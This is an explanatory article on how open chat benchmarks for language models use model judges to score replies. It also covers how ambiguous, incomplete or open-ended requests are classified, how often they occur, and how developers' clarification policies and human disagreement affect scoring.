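# Ambiguous requests and long-form writing in open chat benchmarks for language models

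## How open chat benchmarks produce a score

An open chat benchmark is a fixed set of free-form requests, like those people type into a chat assistant, that researchers use to compare language models. Each model writes a reply to every request. There is no answer key because many different replies could satisfy a request for a travel blog post, a Python script or advice on wrapping a present. Instead, another language model, called the model judge, scores the replies or picks the better of two. A model's score is its average over all requests, and a public ranking called the leaderboard compares the scores of many models.

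The best-known open chat benchmarks are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, all from 2023 and 2024. Developers use their scores to choose between versions of a model, and researchers cite them as evidence of progress in papers on training methods. The choice of requests and the way the judge evaluates replies therefore influence which versions developers choose and which training methods appear to work.

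### Why free-form replies need a judge

Most earlier tests of language models had an answer key. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the model prints a letter and a short program checks it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that such exams miss much of what users like in an assistant. They compared LLaMA-13B, which had learned only to continue text, with Vicuna-13B, the same model trained further on conversations. Their MMLU scores were fairly close, at 47.0 and 52.1, but on MT-Bench, where a judge graded open-ended replies out of 10, they scored 2.61 and 6.39.

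Simple programs cannot do that grading. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of a reply with that of a reference answer, but two good replies to the same request may share few phrases. More references would help, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect enough to cover every acceptable answer. People can grade free-form text, but they are slow and expensive, so a model judge serves as a cheaper substitute.

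A judge can either grade replies one at a time or compare them. In the first method, it reads the request and one reply, then gives a grade, usually from 1 to 10. Each model gets its own score, and adding a new model takes only one more round of grading. But a single grade may be too coarse to show a small difference, and Zheng and colleagues expected grades to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

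The judge may instead see two replies side by side and pick the better one or declare a tie. With 40 models, there are 780 pairs to compare on every request, so benchmark makers compare each model with one fixed opponent, the baseline. A model's win rate is the share of requests on which the judge prefers its reply to the baseline's.

In side-by-side judging, the order of the replies can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of very similar replies in both orders. Its verdicts were consistent in only 65% of cases, and when they weren't, it mostly favoured whichever reply came first. AlpacaEval therefore randomises the order, and Arena-Hard runs every comparison twice. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution, but essays have no reference solution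 to provide.

### Chatbot Arena: ratings from human votes

All four benchmarks use Chatbot Arena as a point of comparison. Zheng and colleagues introduced this public website alongside MT-Bench. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

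To turn votes into a ranking, the site borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings translates into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model that leads another by 80 points should win about 61% of their meetings, and a model with no lead should win half. Chatbot Arena later adopted the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength, assumes that the odds of one beating another depend only on the difference in strength, and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Neither method needs every model to meet every other on the same request, so both can be used on a site where visitors ask whatever they like. Chatbot Arena is not itself a fixed benchmark, because two models on its ranking may never have answered the same request.

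### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions in MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. In one writing question, the model must first write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the response to each turn out of 10, and the model's score is the average of all 160 grades.

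AlpacaEval is ten times larger, with 805 instructions, and simpler in form, since each instruction has a single turn. Its makers chose the instructions to resemble what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chat model. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the makers' own page, describes them as diverse but mainly simple. The original baseline was Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. In the second version, GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's faster successor to GPT-4, is both baseline and judge.

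For each instruction, the judge outputs the probability that the tested model's reply is better than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues define the win rate as 100 times the average of these probabilities. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a set of three instructions, the average would be 0.6 and the win rate 60%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. The leaderboard also lists a win rate that is statistically corrected for reply length.

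### Arena-Hard

By 2024 these sets were too small or too easy to tell strong models apart. To improve on them, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. They dropped duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English, then used software to group the rest into about 4,000 topics.

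GPT-4 Turbo next checked every request for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. One point for each gives a quality score from 0 to 7. The makers threw out requests that scored below 6 and topics whose average fell below 5, then drew two requests from each of 250 topics, which makes 500. (Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, gave a stricter cut-off for topics in its announcement of the benchmark, an average of at least 6.)

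The definition of specificity matters for underspecified requests, which omit something that the quality of an answer depends on. A request earns the specificity point only if it asks for a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". Since 6 points out of 7 suffice, a vague request could still qualify by having all six other qualities, including technical accuracy, but few will. Li and colleagues give "Flirty Texting Strategies" as an example of a low-scoring topic.

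The judge first writes its own answer to the request. It then compares the tested model's reply with that of the baseline, a GPT-4 version from March 2023, and chooses one of five verdicts: a strong or slight preference for either reply, or a tie. A strong preference for the baseline lowers the model's score more than a slight one. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model converts these into a win rate against the baseline. The makers then redraw the verdicts at random 100 times and recompute the win rate each time to estimate how much it would vary by chance, which gives each model a confidence interval.

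### WildBench, step by step

WildBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington, draws its tasks from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between real users and chatbots. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) cut these down to 1,024 tasks in several passes.

The first, mechanical pass removed requests shorter than 10 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, non-English text, and toxic material. It also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user could dominate the set.

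Then three models, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale. The makers removed the tasks that all three rated "easy" or "very easy" and sampled 1,500 of the rest, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's. Finally, human reviewers removed the tasks that made no sense, with the help of GPT-4 Turbo's summary of each user's intent.

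The remaining tasks are longer and messier than those in the other sets. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, reports that the first one fails, gets the same formula again and asks for an alternative. The task includes this whole exchange, and the tested model writes only the next reply.

Each task also has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For example, one user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit of more than 1,200 words, with plenty of factual data and some references to ancient Indian history. The published part of its checklist has six questions, which cover the word count, the poetic language, the presence of data, the role of young people, the Indian references and a clear structure. The drafters added the question about structure, which the user hadn't asked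 for. None of the six questions is about whether the data are true.

The judge reads the checklist as guidance before giving its verdict and does not award a point per question. An 800-word essay plainly fails the first question, but the rules don't specify how much that failure should count against the essay.

WildBench reports two scores. WB-Reward comes from side-by-side comparison with three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The tested model receives +1 where its reply is much better, +0.5 where it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 where it is slightly worse and −1 where it is much worse. Say that on the G20 essay a model does slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo, slightly better than Haiku and much better than Llama 2. Its rewards are −0.5, +0.5 and +1, and their average is 0.33. The final figure averages over all 1,024 tasks, and the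 leaderboard shows it multiplied by 100. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, had 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3 against the three baselines, hence 35.7 overall. (An optional rule turns a slight win into a tie when the winning reply is much the longer.)

For WB-Score, the judge grades each reply from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline. A 5 or 6 means a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or missing information, and a 9 or 10 means a perfect one. Because 5 counts as borderline acceptable, the formula subtracts 5 from each grade and doubles the result. Grades of 8, 6 and 4 on three tasks become 6, 2 and −2, with an average of 2. GPT-4o's published WB-Score is 65.3. The formula cannot exceed 10, so the leaderboard evidently multiplies the result by ten, and 65.3 corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3. A full run of WB-Score took ten minutes and cost $5 in 2024, and WB-Reward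 cost three to four times as much.

The table sets the original designs side by side, with average request lengths as Lin and colleagues measured them.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80, two turns each | 805 | 500 | 1,024, some with earlier turns |
| Origin | handwritten | earlier instruction datasets | Chatbot Arena users | WildChat users |
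| Average request, in characters | 202 | 165 | 406 | 979 |
| Judge's output | grade from 1 to 10 | probability of a win | one of five verdicts, in both orders | one of five verdicts; grade from 1 to 10 |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 2 70B |

### Coverage gaps

A coverage gap is a kind of request, reply or quality that matters to users but that a benchmark omits or does not score properly. It can take three forms, each with a different remedy.

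Some kinds of requests are missing from each benchmark, which is easiest to see in the mix of topics. More than half of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions seek information, such as the capital of Australia, and over 20 ask for recipes, while coding makes up 6% of the set and mathematics 3%. In Arena-Hard, over 57% of requests involve coding and debugging. A model that writes excellent code and dull prose will therefore look better on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, though both scores are accurate averages over their own requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may skew Arena-Hard towards technical subjects.

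Filters also create gaps in a benchmark's coverage, and these are harder to spot because nobody lists what a filter removed. WildBench excludes prompts with fewer than 10 tokens, such as "Write me a poem about autumn", although people surely type such requests every day. It also excludes tasks that three strong models of early 2024 all rated easy. Those ratings depend on the knowledge and reasoning a task needs, which is separate from how much the user left unsaid.

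Li and colleagues provide a serious argument for filtering out vague requests. They sampled requests at each quality score and found that the stronger of two models won more clearly as the score rose, which suggests that vague requests do little to help a judge compare models. But the judge in that experiment was GPT-4 Turbo. The models may have been equally good on the vague requests, or one may have been better in a way GPT-4 Turbo missed, and the experiment does not show which. If the second explanation is even partly right, the filter removes requests on which models differ in ways users would notice.

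A set may also contain the right requests but never call for a certain kind of reply. One example is a clarifying question, which a model asks the user before, or instead of, answering. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard end the exchange after one reply, so the question goes unanswered and the judge compares it with a finished text. MT-Bench has a second turn, but it is written in advance. A model that responds to the Hawaii request by asking which island the user visited is then told to rewrite its previous response with every sentence starting with A. Similarly, a set can include writing requests without calling for long replies. The Hawaii request belongs to MT-Bench's writing category, but a few paragraphs answer it in full.

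The scoring also ignores some qualities even when both request and reply are present. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single score. On the G20 checklist, invented statistics could satisfy the question about data as well as real ones, unless the judge caught them. Adding two hundred essay requests to AlpacaEval would widen its range of topics, but the judge would still return one probability per essay, with no record of whether the essay kept to its word limit.

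### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

All four sets date from when GPT-4 and its immediate successors were the strongest models, and some have become outdated faster than others. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top, or to each other, that it no longer separates them.

MT-Bench is now of little use for ranking current models. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023. When Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models in April 2024, MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of the pairs with confidence, against 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Researchers still cite MT-Bench as a founding protocol. *FairJudge*, a February 2026 paper on training better model judges, is one example.

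According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and lists none of the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. In August 2025 the makers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but scores from a different judge are not comparable with the published ones. The highest entry, at 86.46% after length correction, is a "null model" submitted to show how easy the metric is to game. Papers still use the benchmark. OpenTrain's *AlpacaEval Benchmark Papers*, a catalogue from April 2026, lists twelve, the newest from February 2026.

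AI2's page *WildBench* lists the leaderboard as running, but still with the second version of the tasks, from May 2024, although its makers had planned regular updates. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *WildBench* marks the benchmark as not saturated, based on 71 models. This is some reassurance, but much depends on which models were included, because models have improved greatly since GPT-4o.

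Arena-Hard is the one benchmark here that its makers rebuilt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* covers 72 models on the original version. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024, averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 against a baseline that was by then a year and a half old. The file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer* records the release of version 2.0 (LMArena was Arena's name at the time). SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a software directory, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts for this version, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. A third of the prompts are now for creative writing, which narrows the gap in topic mix.

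Scores on the new version are not comparable with scores on the old one. In the results that Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* collected from September 2025, DeepSeek R1 scores 57.4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, the baseline, scores 50. Papers were still reporting results in January 2026. Wizwand's highest figures are 85.9 overall and 90.8 for creative writing. The test setups behind them may differ, but they suggest that scores on version 2.0 are also nearing the maximum, as win rates against a fixed opponent eventually do.

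Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no such ceiling because the models it compares change as new ones are released. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models on its text ranking as late as 13 October 2026. Arena, too, now sorts requests by difficulty. About a third are classed as hard prompts, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for late 2025 announced a stricter category, Arena Expert, which contains 5.5% of all prompts. The operators select expert prompts for their depth of reasoning and, again, their specificity.

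## What makes a request ambiguous, incomplete or open-ended

Requests can be vague in different ways. A word may have two meanings, a necessary fact may be missing, the answer may depend on personal taste, or the user may have left the choices to the model. Arena-Hard's filter doesn't distinguish between these, because it gives a request either one point for specificity or none.

### Four kinds of request

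*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sorted requests from existing benchmarks along these lines. Strictly, a request is ambiguous if its words have two or more distinct readings. The paper's example is "What is a transformer?" The word can mean a neural network architecture, a film franchise or an electronic device (Malaviya and colleagues, 2025, a later summary of the same title), and each reading has its own complete answer.

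An incomplete request has only one reading but lacks a fact the answer depends on. For example, nobody can answer "What is the best team in the league?" without knowing which league the user means. A subjective request, such as "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?", has an answer that depends on opinions or values, so well-informed people can disagree about it. An open-ended request, such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", allows many detailed replies. Its opposite is a closed-ended request, such as a question about the capital of France.

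One request can be several of these at once. The question about the best team is also subjective, because "best" could refer to current form or to trophies won. Malaviya and colleagues class it as closed-ended too, since the reply should be a single name. A request for a very short answer can therefore be much more underspecified than a request for a long one.

Open-ended requests are the hardest to classify. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) distinguish two reasons why a request might have many good answers. The user may have left out information, as in "Recommend me a good book", which omits their age, interests and language. Or the task itself may allow endless answers, as in "Write a poem about AI", which Kirsten and colleagues count as correctly specified. This seems right for a user who would be happy with any decent poem, but less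 so for one who needs something to read aloud to a class of six-year-olds. An open-ended request is underspecified to the extent that the user would reject some replies that fit its wording.

Researchers also disagree about what "underspecified" means. In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024), the linguists Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle use it as an umbrella term for all ambiguous sentences and some sentences with only one reading. "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" is ambiguous because the telescope may be in the bag or in Andrei's hand. "Don't spend too much" has one reading but omits what the listener should not spend. Two papers on multi-step tasks and conversations, *LHAW* (2026) and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), use the term more narrowly, for missing information but not ambiguity.

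*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gives a practical reason for distinguishing ambiguous requests from incomplete ones. The competing readings of an ambiguous request are visible in its wording, but nothing in the wording of an incomplete request shows that information is missing. A model can therefore assume a value for whatever it lacks, without saying so, and reply confidently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found this pattern in deep research agents, which search for sources and write up the results. When given underspecified requests, the agents most often answered without recognising that anything was missing.

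The missing information is sometimes about the user, such as their expertise, age or location, and sometimes about the reply they want, such as its length, tone or format. One request in Malaviya and colleagues' collection asks for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland starting from Basel. A good itinerary also depends on the user's budget, the activities they enjoy and whether they are bringing children, which the request doesn't mention.

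### A borderline case

"Is coffee good for you?" is harder to classify. The question has one obvious meaning, although "you" could mean people in general or the person asking. A reply about antioxidants and alertness would satisfy many users, but Malaviya and colleagues point out that it would be unacceptable to people with certain health conditions. They suggest asking whether the user has hypertension.

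So the right label depends partly on who is asking. The question is open-ended for a healthy adult, with little missing, but incomplete for someone who has high blood pressure and doesn't mention it, because that fact could reverse the answer. The question is hardly subjective, since researchers can measure coffee's effects on health.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, formally define underspecification as any uncertainty about the user's goal that remains once the chatbot has read the query. Taken literally, that covers almost everything people type, so they grade requests by severity. A case is critical if it is difficult to write a high-quality reply without the missing facts, and minor if it is still possible. The coffee question is probably minor, because a careful reply can list the exceptions.

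*LHAW* measures how severe missing information is by removing it from a task and running AI agents on what remains. If the agents consistently fail, the gap is "outcome-critical"; otherwise it is divergent or benign, depending on how much the results vary. Where it applies, this test is better than judging severity, but it requires a task with a checkable end state, which advice about coffee lacks.

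### How common each kind is

Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 requests at random from five datasets and had GPT-4o assign one or more types to each. It labelled 1.87% ambiguous, 18.27% incomplete, 18.69% subjective and 76.17% open-ended. Missing information was about ten times as common as double meaning, so a benchmark that handled words like "transformer" perfectly would still leave most unclear requests unresolved.

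In a separate step, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each labeled whether a request needed more context. All three labeled 1,881 requests, or 53%, as needing it. Needing context is a much looser standard than being incomplete. For example, the instructions to the models list "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as needing context, because the best explanation depends on how much biology the reader knows.

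The 76% figure is the easiest to misread. It is better evidence that users want extended replies than that three-quarters of their requests are vague. GPT-4o's instructions describe open-ended requests as those that require detailed responses and have no single, concise answer, which fits almost any request for an essay, however precisely worded. WildBench's G20 request, which specifies a word count, a poetic tone and historical references, would qualify.

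GPT-4o's labels are also rough. It labeled 27.46% of requests closed-ended, which adds up to more than 100% with the open-ended share. At least 3.6% of requests must therefore have received both labels, although the definitions are opposites. Requests with two parts may explain some of this overlap. Malaviya and colleagues had people check the follow-up questions that models wrote for these requests, but they don't report checking the type labels this way.

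The percentages also don't describe any one benchmark. Of the 3,580 requests, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, 645 from AlpacaEval, 300 from ExpertQA (a set of expert-written questions), 78 from KIWI (a set of instructions for research writing) and 57 from MT-Bench. The paper gives no breakdown by dataset, and little can be inferred about the smaller ones from the pooled totals. All 57 MT-Bench questions could be ambiguous, or none, and the 654 incomplete requests could include every one from AlpacaEval. These extremes are implausible, but they are consistent with the totals. The sample also omits WildBench and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's filter probably makes incomplete requests rarer there than on Chatbot Arena.

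Herlihy and colleagues looked only for serious gaps. They sampled 600 English requests of at least three words from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4 to grade them. GPT-4 classified more than 23% as critically underspecified (more than 25% according to the paper's conclusion). One user wanted parking near 72nd St but didn't name the city. Another wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they didn't know why.

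In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a similar count on factual questions from four older tests with answer keys. The table lists these counts.

| Count | Requests | What the labeller looked for | Labeller | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | 3,580 from five datasets | essential information missing | GPT-4o | 18.27% |
| Herlihy and colleagues | 600 from OpenAssistant | a gap that makes a good reply difficult | GPT-4 | over 23% |
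| Malaviya and colleagues | the same 3,580 | context would help | three models, all agreeing | 53% |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,824 factual questions | no single interpretation without context | Qwen3-4B | 15.9% to 53.4%, by test |

The share of chat requests labelled incomplete seems to depend mostly on how serious a gap must be for the labeller to count it. Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of requests have serious gaps, and at least half lack some helpful fact. Each of these shares could be off by more than a few percentage points.

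GPT-4 did badly on the one test that Herlihy and colleagues gave it. They wrote requests for films, gifts and house plants with four stated preferences each, then deleted some. A request with at most one preference left counted as critically underspecified. GPT-4 identified only 14% of these requests, and only 1% of those about films. This suggests that it also missed serious gaps in the real requests, but the standard is debatable, since most people could recommend a film to a friend who named only a genre.

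None of these counts covers WildBench. Its makers removed very short requests and kept earlier turns of the conversation, which can supply missing facts. Incomplete requests may therefore be rarer there than on Chatbot Arena.

Huang and colleagues' count shows that questions with an answer key can still be underspecified. For the question in their title, GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which makes sense if "the championship" means the second tier of English football, but the answer key has Manchester City. When a model rewrote the underspecified questions to make them clear, GPT-4o's score on the HotpotQA test rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. That gain is an upper bound, since the rewriting model could see the correct answers. The labels matched expert-checked ones only 77% of the time. For example, Qwen3-4B flagged a clear question as underspecified because historians dispute which disease killed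 Franz Liszt's father.

### How well models guess what users leave out

Missing information would matter less if models reliably guessed it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do when giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each task from existing prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and an analysis of models' mistakes. They included a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. Each prompt then stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and automatic checkers tested the replies against all 20. The model-based checkers agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

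In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a high-level summary, at 70.7%. It was only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

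The models' guesses about unstated requirements also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make product descriptions easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

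Yang and colleagues think this matters more to developers, who reuse a prompt thousands of times, than to people chatting, who need one good reply. But a benchmark is like the developer's case because it gives every new model the same requests. If a judge favors skimmable text, a change in a model's default layout can change its score even when the model follows instructions as well as before.

Stating every requirement makes a request more complete, but models then meet a smaller share of the requirements. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time when a prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also missed others that didn't. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Prompts that stated only a well-chosen subset did better on average than those with the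 full list, and were over 40% shorter.

The experiment tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists. Researchers and annotators thought the requirements were plausible, but real users may not share them. Still, the experiment separates guessing what a user wants from doing what a user says, two abilities that a single benchmark score combines.

### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

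All the counts above treat ambiguity as a property of the request. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that it also depends on what the model knows. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is not ambiguous for a model that has only learned about the 2016 film.

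Tang and colleagues define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. If W is the set of all correct answers and M is the subset the model can give, these numbers are |W| and |M|. For the snake question, |W| is 2, while |M| is 2 for a model that can answer for both films and 1 for a model that can answer for only one. They propose that a model should ask for clarification when |M| is at least 2, answer when it is 1 and abstain when it is 0.

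To find M, they gave each model clarified versions of a question, such as one that names the 1967 film, and checked whether the model reliably gave the matching answer. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, larger models could give more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving them all. Most existing methods of detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous for a given model.

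Human labels were also unreliable. AmbigQA's annotators marked "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous and listed a different answer for each of several years. Tang and colleagues rejected this question because "latest" refers to only one version. They kept "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" because botanists and cooks classify it differently.

The request itself can still be called ambiguous when |M| is 1, but whether a model can detect the ambiguity depends on its knowledge. If that knowledge covers only the remake, a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong answer. GPT-4o, when labelling requests, could likewise mark a word as ambiguous only if its knowledge included the second meaning, so the 1.87% may be somewhat low. The definition counts distinct correct answers, which works for trivia but not for poems or essays, and it ignores readings that a model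 can identify but cannot answer.

Whether information is missing also depends on the model's situation. An assistant that remembers a user's high blood pressure from an earlier conversation has what it needs to answer the coffee question. Benchmarks remove this difference by giving every model the same text and no memory of the user, but they cannot equalise models' knowledge of the world. If the user asks about the snake, a model with knowledge of both films may name two actors or ask which film the user means, while a model with knowledge of only one confidently names one actor. The judge then has to decide which reply is better.

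## How judges score replies to ambiguous requests

A model answering the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* could also name one actor and say which film it has assumed. A model can therefore respond to an underspecified request in four ways: pick one reading without comment, state an assumption and answer, cover several readings, or ask the user what they meant. A judge that favours one of these will raise the scores of models that use it, whether or not it is the most helpful choice.

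### When each reply helps

Picking one reading without comment gives the shortest reply. This works when nearly everyone who types the request means the same thing, but it works badly when the user can't notice a mistake. For example, someone who asks who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book*, meaning the 1967 film, may believe the answer "Scarlett Johansson", who voiced Kaa in the 2016 film.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a less obvious problem. A parent might ask whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, or an employer which applicant is most "qualified". Both words have several legitimate meanings. If the model settles on one, its criterion replaces the user's, and the user may never consider the alternatives. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this does harm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to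 choose one meaning to be useful.

Stating the assumption takes only a sentence. If a five-day Swiss itinerary opens with the assumption of a moderate budget and no children, the user can see what to correct, although a family would still have to discard much of it. Covering several readings works for the snake question, which needs only two names, but is much less practical for the itinerary, because every combination of budget, interests and family would need its own plan.

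A clarifying question avoids the wasted draft but makes the user wait and type again. Let p be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, W the time a wrong guess costs the user, and Q the time it takes to answer a question. Asking saves time on average when

p × W > Q

If a wrong itinerary wastes ten minutes and a question takes 30 seconds to answer, asking saves time on average once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 5%. If a stated assumption lets the user spot the mistake within a minute, the threshold rises to 50%. Asking is therefore useful less often when the model states its assumptions clearly.

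### What developers ask of their models

Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025), a model should weigh these same drawbacks. It should first try to fill gaps from the conversation or a search, then usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. It should ask first only if a wrong assumption would do too much harm, or if the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available.

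In OpenAI's examples, a model asked "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch. Asking which Rochester the user means is a violation. For "Who's on the roster of the giants?", the model should ask whether the user means the baseball team in San Francisco, the American football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan. Guessing is a violation unless the model has a record that the user supports San Francisco. Presumably the two examples differ because users are much more likely to mean one Rochester than any other, while no Giants team is such a clear favorite. For a Valentine's card to a husband, the model should ask about tone and shared memories, and a generic card is a violation.

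Anthropic's guidance more strongly favours answering. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes the instructions given to Claude in the company's chat app in April 2026. When a request leaves out minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt straight away. It should ask first only when it cannot answer without the missing information, for example because the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. Anthropic's *system prompts* similarly instruct Claude to address an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to try to ask at most one question per response.

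The two policies seem to conflict over the Valentine's card. A model can write one without further details, so Anthropic's instructions favour a draft, but OpenAI's guidelines reject that approach. A judge that prefers drafts to questions would reward Anthropic's policy, and one with the opposite preference would reward OpenAI's, even if both models wrote equally good cards.

### Where people themselves disagree

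Users also disagree about which reply is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of replies, mostly to requests from real users. Earlier releases of the datasets had merged these judgements into a single verdict per pair, but this study used the individual judgements.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four people compared the replies in each pair and said whether one was slightly better, one was significantly better, or neither was better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people graded each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two replies' grades as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

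A pair of replies counts as diverging if people disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, people diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply was significantly preferred by at least one person.

Developers who train models on such data usually treat disagreement as noise. Zhang and colleagues checked this by reading a sample of the diverging pairs and sorting the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, and the table lists the six categories that don't involve refusals.

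| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Errors account for a minority of the disagreements. More often, people wanted different things. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a kind of database software. Both replies were based on sensible readings of the request. One was an introduction from a robust and scalable server, and the other was the software's command prompt, ready for input.

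The researchers blamed underspecification only in cases like this one, where the two replies followed different valid readings. Many of the other disagreements also come from something the user left out. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made the better gift and received replies of 356 and 53 words. They classed that pair under verbosity, but the user hadn't said how much detail they wanted. Another user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked what it meant, and people disagreed about how technical the explanation should be. If underspecification also includes missing facts about the reader and the desired reply, it explains much more than a fifth of the disagreements.

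Under the narrow definition, people disagreed because of the request on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs (20% of 39%) and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are rough because the researchers read at most 150 disagreements from each dataset, and their own labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### How often a judge names a winner

Zhang and colleagues then gave a model judge pairs from both datasets, using Arena-Hard's instructions, and counted how often it chose a winner rather than a tie.

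| How people had judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

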